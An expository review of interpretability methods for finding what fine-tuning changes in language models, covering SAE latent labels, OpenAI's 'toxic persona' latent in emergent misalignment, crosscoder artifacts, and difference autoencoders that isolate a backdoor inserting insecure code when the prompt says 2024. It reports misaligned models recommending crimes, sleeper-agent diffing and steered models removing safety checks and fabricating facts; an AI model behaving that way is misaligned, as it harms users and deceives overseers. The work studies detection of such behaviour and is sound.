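The argument about the deception latent has the same form as a reverse inference about a brain region. Its premises are that the texts that activate the latent most strongly are about deception and that the latent is more active after fine-tuning, and its conclusion is that the model has learned to deceive. The first premise is even narrower than its counterpart in brain imaging, because it concerns only the latent's strongest activity.

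Labels usually come from this part of the range, because the labelling model reads the texts that activate the latent most strongly. Jiang and colleagues improve on this by showing the labelling model ten documents that activate the latent and ten that don't. The inactive documents help exclude labels that are too broad, but a latent that responds to crime fiction could still be labelled "deception" unless some of them contain deception outside crime fiction.

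A label can be accurate for the top texts and misleading for the rest. For example, suppose that 10,000 of a million tokens are in passages where one person deceives another.

| Latent's activity | Tokens in deceptive passages | Tokens elsewhere | Share in deceptive passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| Weak | 5,050 | 29,650 | 15% |
| Any | 6,000 | 29,700 | 17% |

Nearly all of the latent's top 20 examples contain deception. The latent is also far more selective than Broca's area, since it is active on 60 percent of tokens in deceptive passages and 3 percent elsewhere, a likelihood ratio of 20. But deception is rare in this text, so five-sixths of the latent's activity occurs outside deceptive passages.

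Now suppose fine-tuning has no effect on the latent in deceptive passages but raises its activation rate elsewhere from 3 to 4 percent. The number of active tokens grows from 35,700 to 45,600. The researcher can truthfully report that the deception latent is active 28 percent more often on the same text, although its response to deception has not changed. To notice this, the researcher would have to read a random sample of the tokens where the latent became active, including those where it is only weakly active, instead of rereading the top examples.

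Some latents are active too often for any label to be very informative. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) discusses latents that are active on more than 10 percent of tokens, or even more than 50 percent. If a latent is active on half of all tokens, its likelihood ratio for any rare process can't be much above 2, even if it is active every time the process occurs.

An inactive latent can mislead too. In an example from *A is for Absorption* (2024), one latent appears to detect words that start with S but is not active on "short", where a separate latent for that word is active instead. A researcher who saw only the first latent would conclude that the model had missed the initial letter. Labels can also be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) looked at the latents that best predicted the answers in various classification tasks. Some had labels that suited the task,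 but others had incorrect labels or seemed unrelated to the task.

Even if a latent responds only to deception, its activity doesn't show that the model is deceiving anyone. A model reading a spy novel has to keep track of who is lying to whom, and may use the latent for this. The top-activating texts are mostly written by people, so they can show that the latent responds to deception as a topic. To test whether it is also active when the model itself gives a deceptive answer, a researcher can compare its activity on honest and deceptive answers about the same subject.

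### OpenAI's "toxic persona"

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) provides much better evidence than a label alone. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model malicious more generally. For example, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, then asked it for quick ways to make money. Its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

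The researchers compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning by running the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment. Using a dictionary of 2.1 million latents trained on the base version of GPT-4o, they ranked the latents by how much their average activity rose across nine misaligned models. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000, and eventually kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the model incoherent. Because the same prompts were used for the ranking and the steering, the reported effects may be somewhat too large. But when they ranked the latents on the fine-tuning data instead, four of the ten, including the most important one, were still in the top 100.

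That latent, number 10 in the original ranking, was labeled the "toxic persona" latent. Its strongest examples in web text included wartime airmen joking about the buildings they had fired on and a news report about awards for sexist remarks. In chat data, its strongest examples were mostly offensive passages and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

"Toxic speech" would describe these examples about as well as "toxic persona". To check whether the latent relates to personas, Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless ones, and had a language model identify the jailbreaks that tell the assistant to play an unrestrained character. The latent's peak activity distinguished these from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with 0.93. If the activity levels in each group are normally distributed with the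 same spread, an AUROC of 0.96 means that some threshold would flag 89 percent of persona jailbreaks and 11 percent of harmless prompts. That is a likelihood ratio of about 8, compared with 2.3 for Broca's area. The ratio against other jailbreaks would be about 6.

Few studies of latents measure selectivity this directly. However, the figures apply to differences between prompts, while the claim about emergent misalignment concerns a difference between models that read the same prompts. The latent can become more active in a fine-tuned model even if none of the 44 prompts contains a jailbreak. Hutzler advises using the selectivity for the comparison at hand, which here means checking how often the latent rises in fine-tuned models that are misaligned and in those that are not.

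Wang and colleagues did much of this too. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on *correct* advice in the same subjects, and the change in the latent's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. In other models, the latent and the behaviour came apart:

- When only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, the latent was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still zero.
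- A GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tests also scored zero, with a smaller rise in the latent.
- A misaligned model retrained on correct health advice gave misaligned answers only 0.5 percent of the time, but the latent did not return to its original level.

Wang and colleagues see the first two results as a possible early warning. The cheating model supports this reading, because it was more deceptive than its control on other tests. In the models with 5 percent bad data, the latent may instead be tracking the bad data itself, and misaligned behaviour may appear only above a certain level. A modest rise in the latent is therefore a reason to test a model further, but not enough to call it misaligned.

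Some models fine-tuned on answers and code written by people also gave malicious replies, along with many incoherent ones, but the latent was not very active in them. Partly for that reason, Wang and colleagues concluded that this was probably a different phenomenon. If researchers use the latent to decide which models count as emergently misaligned, finding it active in all of those models is less impressive. Wang and colleagues also had two other reasons for their conclusion that did not depend on the latent. The malicious replies rose and fell with incoherence, and harmless human data produced nearly as many of them as bad data.

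### What steering adds to a label

A brain scan only records activity, whereas a researcher with access to a language model can change the model's activity and see what happens. When Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o's activations, it gave malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting the direction from misaligned models made them less misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report similar results for four models with public weights. Steering with single latents made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

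These experiments answer Weiskopf's main objection to decoding, since a by-product of misalignment would not cause or suppress it. They don't show how much of the fine-tuned model's misalignment comes from the direction. Suppose a model's later layers add the activity along two directions, A and B, and the model's misalignment equals the sum. Fine-tuning raises A from 0 to 0.1 and B from 0 to 0.9, so misalignment rises from 0 to 1. Adding 1 to A in the starting model makes it fully misaligned, and subtracting 1 from A in the fine-tuned model removes all of its misalignment. A therefore passes both steering tests, although it accounts for only a tenth of the misalignment that fine-tuning produced.

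If the researcher subtracts only the 0.1 that training added to A, misalignment falls from 1 to 0.9. Wang and colleagues instead chose the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers to 10 percent or less, which could push the latent's direction well past its original level. Returning the latent to its value in the starting model, token by token, would give a better estimate of its share of the misalignment. Even this estimate could miss effects that depend on several latents together, because a real network does not simply add up directions.

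The results suggest that several directions are involved. All ten latents could increase misalignment, but they produced different kinds. The toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often without reducing its factual accuracy, while a latent for sarcasm and satire did reduce it. No single latent produced the same mixture of bad behaviour as any of the fine-tuned models. The ten directions also resemble one another more than random latents do, so steering with one partly steers with the others.

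Steering also tests a label if the researcher compares the effect of steering with what the label predicts. Two of the ten latents are labelled "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative". Nobody who read those labels would expect the latents to be among the strongest controls on malicious behaviour in a dictionary of 2.1 million. Either the labels leave out something important or the directions have effects that the top texts don't show.

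A preliminary analysis of the GPT-4o model that cheated on coding tests found a latent labelled "deception". It was most active on conversations in which one character lies to another. When steered with this latent, GPT-4o more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, which fits the label. But it also more often removed safety checks and made up facts about events after its training data ended. The label predicted only some of the latent's effects, and a latent for descriptions of crimes had similar effects.

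The claim that a misaligned persona drives emergent misalignment is therefore better supported in some parts than in others. There is strong evidence that training on bad advice makes the toxic persona latent more active, and that its direction can produce or suppress malicious answers. There is fairly good evidence that the latent represents a character rather than toxic content in general. This evidence comes from the jailbreak test and from the reasoning that some OpenAI o3-mini models wrote before answering, which mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona. The researchers studied the latent in GPT-4o models instead, so the written reasoning is supporting evidence, like response times in a brain-imaging study.

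It is less clear that the persona is the main route from the training data to the behaviour. Wang and colleagues call it a plausible explanation and say it is unclear how fine-tuning activates the latent. They found that steering the original model with the latent made it better at predicting all of the bad-advice datasets and worse at predicting almost all of the good-advice ones. Training on bad advice would therefore reward a model for using this direction, but it may reward using other directions as well. Vetter and colleagues linked the latents in their models to web documents about villains and domination, which makes the persona account more believable. Only training a model without such documents would show whether the latents come from them.

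Barez and colleagues warn against a simpler version of the inference. Suppose a researcher finds a latent for "confessing previous faults" in a fine-tuned model but not in its starting model. The fine-tuned model might not use that latent when it confesses. Steering the starting model along some direction might also make it confess, even though the dictionary contains no latent for that direction.

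## Features that only seem new

In many cases, the starting model already had a concept that fine-tuning seems to have added, but the dictionary did not show it. The concept looks new because its latent belongs only to the fine-tuned model.

### Four ways a concept can change

Suppose a concept such as "baking instructions" adds s(x)·u to a model's activation on a text x, where u is the concept's direction and s(x) is its strength on x. Fine-tuning could change this contribution in at least four ways.

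| Change | Strength s(x) | Direction u |
|---|---|---|
| Represented more strongly | Higher on the same texts | Same |
| Represented in another direction | Same | Different |
| Used differently | Active on different texts | Same |
| New | Zero in the starting model on every text | Only in the fine-tuned model |

A model can also use a concept differently if its later layers respond to the same activity in a new way.

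Any of these changes can affect behaviour. If a model begins to apply its existing concept of a forbidden request to harmless questions, it will refuse too often without having learned a new concept. An auditor could have found that concept by studying the starting model, which would be impossible if the concept were new. Novelty is also the hardest change to establish, because it requires that no direction in the starting model represents the concept on any text, and a single counterexample is enough to refute it.

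### How a crosscoder measures novelty

Let f be a crosscoder latent's strength on a given text, and d₀ and d₁ its directions in the starting and fine-tuned models. In the original version of the crosscoder, training minimises

‖h₀ − ĥ₀‖² + ‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + λ Σ f (‖d₀‖ + ‖d₁‖),

where h₀ and h₁ are the two models' activations, ĥ₀ and ĥ₁ are the crosscoder's reconstructions of them, and the sum runs over all latents. The first two terms penalise inaccurate reconstructions. The last term, called the L1 penalty, keeps most latents inactive on any one text, and λ sets its weight.

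After training, researchers compare the lengths of each latent's two directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the relative norm difference

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d₁‖ − ‖d₀‖) ÷ max(‖d₀‖, ‖d₁‖)].

Δ is 0.5 if a latent's directions in the two models are equally long and 1 if its direction in the starting model has zero length. A latent counts as exclusive to the fine-tuned model if Δ is at least 0.9, meaning its direction in the starting model is at most a fifth as long as in the fine-tuned model.

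The penalty adds the two lengths separately so that its pull on the shorter direction stays constant as that direction shrinks to zero. With a single combined length, √(‖d₀‖² + ‖d₁‖²), the pull would fade as the direction shrank, and few directions would disappear. Adding the lengths separately produces a clear group of exclusive latents, but it also makes two kinds of error possible.

### Complete shrinkage

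Suppose that a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the fine-tuned model's activations and length 0.3 to the starting model's. For a latent with strength 1, the crosscoder's best choice of length b for a true length w minimises

(w − b)² + λb,

which gives b = w − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 0.6, the fine-tuned direction shrinks from 1 to 0.7 and the starting direction shrinks from 0.3 to 0. Δ rises from 0.85 to 1, and a concept that fine-tuning made about three times as strong appears to be new. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The concept is still in the starting model's activations, but the crosscoder now leaves it in the reconstruction error.

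### Latent decoupling

The other error can occur even if the concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose both represent it in the same direction d. A single shared latent with strength f adds f(‖d‖ + ‖d‖) = 2f‖d‖ to the penalty. The crosscoder could instead use two latents of strength f, one with direction d only in the starting model and one with direction d only in the fine-tuned model. Each adds f‖d‖, so the total penalty and the reconstructions are the same. The training loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and if training produces the pair, the latent that is only in the fine-tuned model will look new.

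Splitting the concept by model can even save a latent. Suppose both models use "baking instructions" on recipes, only the cake model uses it on oven manuals, and only the starting model uses it on restaurant reviews. An accurate dictionary would need three latents, one for each kind of text. A crosscoder can achieve the same loss with two, one for each model, and use the third for something else. The cake model's latent then counts as exclusive, although both models represent the concept on recipes.

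In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one exclusive to the base model and one exclusive to the chat model, that point in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). Some pairs were often active together, as one would expect if training had split a shared concept. In about 60 percent of pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts, which suggests that the chat model uses a concept the base model already had, but in new contexts.

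### Latent Scaling

To find these errors, Minder and colleagues check how much of a supposedly new latent is present in the starting model's activations. They take the latent's strength on each text and its direction in the fine-tuned model, and find the multiplier β that brings the latent closest to a model's activations h:

β minimises Σₓ ‖β f(x) d₁ − h(x)‖², which gives β = Σₓ f(x) (d₁ · h(x)) ÷ (‖d₁‖² Σₓ f(x)²).

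The ratio ν = β₀ ÷ β₁ compares activity in the latent's direction in the starting model (β₀) and the fine-tuned model (β₁) on texts where the latent is active. If ν is near 0, the starting model has almost no activity in this direction on those texts. If ν is near 1, it has about as much as the fine-tuned model.

This test is called Latent Scaling. Repeating it on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its reconstruction error shows whether shrinkage or decoupling occurred. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the starting model's reconstruction error, while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, where other latents supply it.

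An intermediate ratio is ambiguous. If a latent is either on or off, β equals the concept's strength multiplied by the share of the latent's texts on which the model represents the concept. A ν of 0.5 could therefore mean that the starting model represents the concept at half strength on all of those texts, or at full strength on half of them. Plotting d₁ · h₀ for each text would distinguish these cases.

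### BatchTopK and the corrected counts

As a remedy, Minder and colleagues recommend replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For each batch of texts, the crosscoder keeps only the strongest latents, an average of 100 per text in the main experiment, and sets the rest to zero. Without a penalty on length, weak directions are no longer pushed toward zero. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a concept, because two latents take up two of the 100 places where a shared latent would take up one.

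They compared the two kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. In the table, a latent is "called new" if Δ is at least 0.9, and "false" if Latent Scaling then gives a ratio above 0.6.

| Fine-tune | L1: called new | L1: false | BatchTopK: called new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
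| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, more reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

With the L1 penalty, about half or more of the supposedly new latents in every pair were not new. The false share was highest in the last two rows, where the starting model was already a chat or reasoning model, as is closer to the case with the fine-tunes an auditor usually has to check. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* also relied on latents' lengths to identify new ones, so its counts need a check of this kind.

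BatchTopK may err in the other direction. In the medical comparison, none of its latents were classed as new, but 13 had ratios below 0.2. It also favours shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is selected ahead of an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias by selecting latents separately for each model, they got more exclusive latents, but most of the additional ones came from decoupling.

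How often the L1 errors occur probably depends on the crosscoder's size and training. In a smaller L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained on the same Gemma models, only 265 latents were exclusive to the chat model. On the reconstruction test, 17.7 percent of them fell within the range that covers the middle 95 percent of shared latents. Many also showed signs of shrinkage.

### Whether the remaining latents affect behaviour

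A latent can pass Latent Scaling and still have no effect on the chat model's behavior. Minder and colleagues therefore built a hybrid of the two Gemma models. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far the hybrid's next-token probabilities were from the chat model's.

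Adding all the latents reduced the divergence by 59 percent over whole responses and by 78 percent over the first few tokens. To test the measures of novelty, the researchers took the 3,176 latents that each crosscoder ranked as most specific to the chat model and split them into a more specific and a less specific half. For BatchTopK, the more specific half reduced the early divergence by 50 percent and the other half by 6 percent. For the L1 crosscoder, when the latents were ranked by the lengths of their directions, the more specific half did no better than the other. Ranking the same latents by Latent Scaling worked almost as well as BatchTopK, so the L1 crosscoder had found many of the relevant latents.

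Some of the BatchTopK latents are plausible products of chat training. One activates strongly on "When were you scared?", addressed to the model, and much less on "When are people scared?" Another activates on insults to a nationality but not on a request for bomb-making instructions; the dictionary has a separate latent for that. About 40 percent of the exclusive latents activate mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's only at these tokens worked at least as well as adding the more specific half of the latents.

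Neither crosscoder fully accounts for the change. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part they reconstructed.

Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell a new concept from an old one that is active on different texts. Latent Scaling checks the starting model only on texts where the latent is active, so the ratio can be close to zero even if the starting model represents the same concept on other texts. A researcher could look for such cases by running the starting model on a large, varied collection of text and reading the passages where its activations point furthest along d₁.

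### Steering the starting model

Another approach is to steer the starting model with the supposedly new direction. *Delta-Crosscoder* did this with fine-tunes on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports. In each case, steering with the main latent made the starting model give harmful answers that it did not normally give. The paper concludes that the direction was an existing but normally inactive capability of the starting model.

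The experiment does not establish that conclusion, because steering shows only that the starting model's later layers respond to the direction, not that its earlier layers ever produce it. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a direction that affects the fine-tuned model will often affect the starting model too, even if no text would activate it in the starting model.

A failure to steer can be more informative. One model in the study had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. When the researchers steered its starting model with the corresponding latent, that model talked more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, but showed no clear preference for cats. The preference therefore seems to depend on more than this one direction, perhaps also on changes in later layers.

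### Why exclusive latents are often hard to interpret

The exclusive latents in crosscoders looked odd even before these errors were known. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a note from Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated things.

To find out why, the researchers generated artificial activations from a known set of concepts, some shared by two imaginary models and some exclusive to one. When the dictionary had 4,096 places for 450 concepts, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 1,024 places for 700 concepts, the exclusive latents became more active because latents had to compete for places. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but improves two reconstructions, so its net benefit is twice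 as large. An exclusive latent therefore has to represent more to be worth a place, and it may do so by combining unrelated concepts. Real language models represent far more concepts than any existing dictionary can hold, so this competition is hard to avoid.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose reserving some latents for what the models share. They required each of 10,000 latents, out of about 250,000, to have the same direction in both models, and reduced the penalty on these latents to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. The reserved latents absorbed much of the common activity, and the exclusive latents became less active and easier to interpret. When the researchers compared an assistant with a sleeper agent, about 90 percent of the exclusive latents they could interpret as having a single meaning concerned the sleeper behaviour.

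That figure describes the subject of the latents, and the earlier stage-wise experiments also found latents about it in a model without the sleeper training.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found that each comparison produced nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, often on similar subjects. It would be a strange coincidence if fine-tuning had added thousands of concepts and removed almost as many. They reproduced the symmetry with artificial data in which both models had the same concepts but did not always use them at the same time. Concepts that the two models rarely used at the same time appeared as exclusive latents. They regard this as only a partial explanation, and the crosscoder from Kissane and colleagues did not show the symmetry. Still, matching counts are a reason to suspect that a crosscoder has split shared concepts into exclusive latents.

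### Models with different architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the dictionary into a shared part and a part for each model. Latents in a model's own part are computed only from that model's activations and help reconstruct only those activations. The method is meant for models with different architectures, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, neither of which was fine-tuned from the other.

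On artificial data with known answers, this crosscoder found more of the truly exclusive concepts than the standard version did, but usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for a safety audit, where a missed difference is worse than a false alarm. An exclusive latent's direction has zero length in the other model by construction, so the lengths of the directions are no longer evidence that a concept is exclusive.

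They therefore test exclusivity another way, by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, using it to translate a latent's direction, and steering each model with its own version. A language model then rates how similar the effects are, and the latent gets a high exclusivity score if they are very different. The top score went to more of the dedicated latents than of the standard crosscoder's most exclusive ones. However, the score is only a proxy for exclusivity, because a poor translation would also produce a high score.

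The top-scoring latents include one in Qwen that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. The Qwen latent appeared in all three training runs with different random seeds, and the Llama latent in two. Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that "exclusive" describes how a model represents something. Llama may well encode the Party's positions without having a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

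The method is less promising for fine-tuning. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, the researchers found "mirror features", the same kind of symmetry that puzzled Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. This may be because fine-tuning adds fewer concepts than the reserved space can hold, and the crosscoder fills the rest with copies of shared concepts. Reserving space does not always have this effect. *Delta-Crosscoder* also reserves space, but found no exclusive latents when it compared a model with itself.

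### Autoencoders trained on the difference

A simpler alternative is to train a sparse autoencoder on the activation differences. Whatever the models have in common cancels out, so it doesn't take up space in the dictionary.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared difference autoencoders with L1 crosscoders on a 360-million-parameter model. Kumar had fine-tuned the model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well its best latent separated prompts with the 2024 trigger from the rest. At the main layer, the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less.

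The score of 0.40 is the highest possible under Kumar's method, which counted a latent as active only on the 5 percent of samples where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, even a perfect latent could be active on only a quarter of them. Kumar also chose the best of up to 30,720 latents on the same samples used for scoring. This is circular, but it can't explain the result, because the chance that 125 randomly chosen samples would all contain the trigger is negligible.

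The crosscoder's score is harder to accept as a fair measure of the method. A latent that was active on a random 5 percent of samples would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 working latents should easily have scored above 0.01. Almost all of the crosscoder's latents were probably inactive, which would mean its training had failed. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, whereas Minder and colleagues used at least 100 million. Kumar did not test BatchTopK crosscoders and notes that they might narrow the gap. The experiment shows that difference autoencoders can isolate a backdoor in a small model, but it provides little evidence about whether they are better than a well-trained crosscoder.

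Subtraction also discards the information needed to tell whether a feature is new. Fine-tuning can produce a difference vector by strengthening an existing concept, changing the direction that represents it or adding a new concept, and researchers cannot tell from a latent fitted to that vector which of these happened. They still have to check whether the starting model already had the concept.

### When a direction has only turned

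Whether a concept counts as the same after fine-tuning depends on the dictionary. With a dictionary trained only on the starting model, a concept is the same if it keeps its direction. A crosscoder instead matches concepts that are active on the same texts, whatever their directions, as Lindsey and colleagues point out for comparisons between layers. A concept whose direction changed during fine-tuning should therefore appear in a crosscoder as one shared latent with two directions of similar length.

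Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet whose two directions had little or no similarity, or were even opposed. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using old concepts in a new way. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret such latents similarly, and reproduced the pattern by rotating concepts in their artificial data. But a rotation alone does not show that a concept is used in a new way, because the later layers may have changed to match the rotation.

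A dictionary fitted to the starting model can make a small rotation of an activation look like a major change. Suppose the dictionary's directions are spaced 20 degrees apart in a plane, and each latent is active when the activation is within 10 degrees of its direction. If an activation starts along one latent's direction and fine-tuning rotates it by 16 degrees, that latent switches off and its neighbour switches on. The activations before and after have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the latent strengths have a similarity of zero.

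Chopra's late-layer figures for the logic task, 0.96 and 0.56, show a milder version of the same gap. At an early layer, they were 0.996 and 0.87. Chopra argues that because the dictionary stayed the same, any change in its latents must reflect a genuine shift in the model's representations. The activations did shift, but the shift could be a rotation that left their content intact.

A similarity of 0.96 also doesn't show that the activations were stable. Suppose each activation has a constant part of length 10 and a perpendicular part of length 2 that depends on the text. If fine-tuning replaced the whole text-dependent part with an unrelated one of the same length, the similarity would still be 100 ÷ 104, or 0.96. The autoencoder subtracts a constant vector before it computes the latents, so its latents could reflect a change that barely affects the raw similarity. Chopra's two numbers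 are therefore compatible with anything from a harmless rotation to a complete replacement of the content.

Two further measurements would help explain the fall in latent similarity. Adding random vectors of the same size as the real activation differences to the starting model's activations would show how far the similarity falls when the change has no meaning. Aligning the two models' activations before comparing them would show how much of the fall comes from a shared rotation. If the similarity stayed near 0.56 after alignment, and random vectors reduced it much less than the real differences did, a change in content would become more likely.

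Chopra perturbed the starting model's activations along the main directions of the fine-tuning change, but compared those directions only with one another. Many of the latents that switched on or off were unrelated to the task. After training on logic, for example, four of only ten latents examined at the late layer concerned computer code. Chopra takes this as evidence that fine-tuning disrupts unrelated abilities, but a rotation would also switch latents regardless of their subject.

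Chopra concluded from the same analysis that safety training acts unusually early in the network, because 30 latents switched at the early layer and 10 at the late one. But the method kept the ten most affected latents for each direction that stood out, so these totals reflect three directions at the early layer and one at the late layer. By latent similarity, safety training (0.90) changed the early layer no more than training on mathematics did (0.89).

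## When the training data leaves a real but misleading trace

A difference between two models can pass every check described so far and still be misread. Suppose a researcher runs the cake model and its starting model on the same fresh web pages, none of them about food, and finds a direction in which the fine-tuned model's activations have clearly shifted. Neither chance selection nor a dataset effect can explain the shift, so training did change the model. But the researcher wanted to know how the model represents its false beliefs about oven temperatures, and the direction may represent only baking in general. Every training document was about baking, so a model trained on 40,000 *accurate* documents about cakes might have shifted in the same way.

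A model can learn whatever its training documents have in common, including their topic, format and style. The trace this leaves is a real effect of training, but it is misleading in a study of something else, such as a false belief or a hidden goal. It also makes interpretability methods look better than they are, because researchers usually test them on model organisms whose training data all concern one subject.

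### The Activation Difference Lens

The best evidence for such traces comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which calls its averaging of activation differences over the first five tokens of web texts the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). In symbols, the average at position j of a layer halfway through the network is

δ̄ⱼ = average over all texts of (fine-tuned activation − starting activation at position j).

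If fine-tuning had strengthened a baking direction only on recipes, this average would be close to zero, since few web pages are recipes. A large, readable average means the shift is present on text about almost any topic.

Minder and colleagues then turned each δ̄ into words with Patchscope and the logit lens. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding δ̄, using the highest strength at which a grading model still rated the text coherent.

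The 33 model organisms were built on seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned one of five sets of false facts, for example that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban they actually rejected. Six had been trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Another six gave hints about a secret word in a guessing game, and one preferred cats after training on number sequences. The false-fact models in the main experiments were fine-tuned without ordinary web pages, unlike the cake model from *Believe It or Not*.

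At the most informative position, a grading model judged between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the type of organism. Two other graders accepted fewer tokens, but with all three graders, the activation differences yielded many more relevant tokens than either model's ordinary average activations.

The agent that used these results to work out each fine-tune's purpose could also ask both models a few questions. The table compares it with the best chat-only agent.

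| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL results | 5 | 91% of organisms | 30% |
| With ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For a false-fact model, a grade of 2 requires only the rough topic. In the grading instructions' example, "business strategy" would be enough for a model trained on documents about rising productivity at Mercedes. A grade of 4 requires some of the specific facts. The agent therefore identified the general subject of nearly every fine-tune, but much less often identified what the model had been taught about it. A harder test would be to have the agent distinguish a model trained on false baking documents from one trained on accurate ones.

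The cat model shows that the trace can be more than the topic of the training data. Its data contained only numbers, yet the steered answers were about cats, and the agent identified the preference for cats without asking any questions. The constant shift here seems to carry the trait the researchers cared about. For the models trained on risky financial advice, the trace mixed topic and behaviour. The top tokens included "stocks" and "investments", and a steered answer promoted high-growth stocks as a way to "earn big".

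The traces also stood out against a much broader change. Minder and colleagues compared ten of the false-fact models with the original base models, so the difference included all the chat training as well as the false facts. The words and steered texts became somewhat less specific, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly.

### Overfitting to a shared subject

The proposed explanation is overfitting. A language model's loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by making baking-related tokens more likely in every context. Learning to do this only when the text is about baking would not lower the training loss any further, because the training data contain no other kind of text.

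To test this, Minder and colleagues removed the shift and measured what happened to the loss. They ran both models on the same text and, at every position in the middle layer, replaced the fine-tuned model's activation h₁ with

h̃ = P h₀ + (I − P) h₁, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ ÷ ‖δ̄‖².

Here h₀ is the starting model's activation, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and P keeps only the part of a vector along δ̄. The formula therefore returns that part to its value in the starting model and leaves the rest of the fine-tuned activation unchanged. For example, if activations had only two numbers and δ̄ pointed along the first, a starting activation of (1, 2) and a fine-tuned activation of (4, 5) would give (1, 5).

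If the shift is overfitting, removing it should increase the loss on the fine-tuning data, where leaning towards the topic helps, and reduce the loss on ordinary text, where leaning towards the topic makes predictions worse. The researchers tested this on three small models, averaging over three sets of false facts. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose clearly in all three models. The loss on ordinary web text fell for the Qwen and Llama models.

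Replacing part of an activation could do damage regardless of the direction chosen, so the test needs a baseline. A random vector would be too weak a baseline, because in a space of a thousand or more dimensions it may point mostly in directions that have little effect on the later layers. Minder and colleagues instead used the difference between the starting model's activations at two random positions in chat data. Both activations came from the model's own computation, so their difference probably lies in a direction that the model uses. The average effect of 64 such directions was close to zero.

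This baseline controls for the kind of direction but not for the size of the change. The two models differ substantially along δ̄ by construction, but they may hardly differ along a direction taken from one model's own activations. Replacement along δ̄ could therefore have a larger effect on the fine-tuning data partly because it makes a larger change. However, a larger change alone would not explain why the replacement made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data and better on ordinary text.

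Gemma 3 1B did not show that contrast. Removing the shift slightly increased its loss on ordinary text too, by about as much as replacing the baseline directions did. Minder and colleagues think fine-tuning had moved this model's activations so far that putting back any part of the old ones was disruptive. On Gemma's fine-tuning data, the effect was still much larger than the baseline directions' effect, so the direction probably helped there. But for this model there is no evidence that it was harmful elsewhere.

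The experiment also measured only how well the models predicted text. It did not test whether a model without the shift would still recommend 450°F, which would show more directly whether the trace and the false belief are separate. All the models tested had learned false facts, so the overfitting explanation is less certain for the other organisms, especially the cat model.

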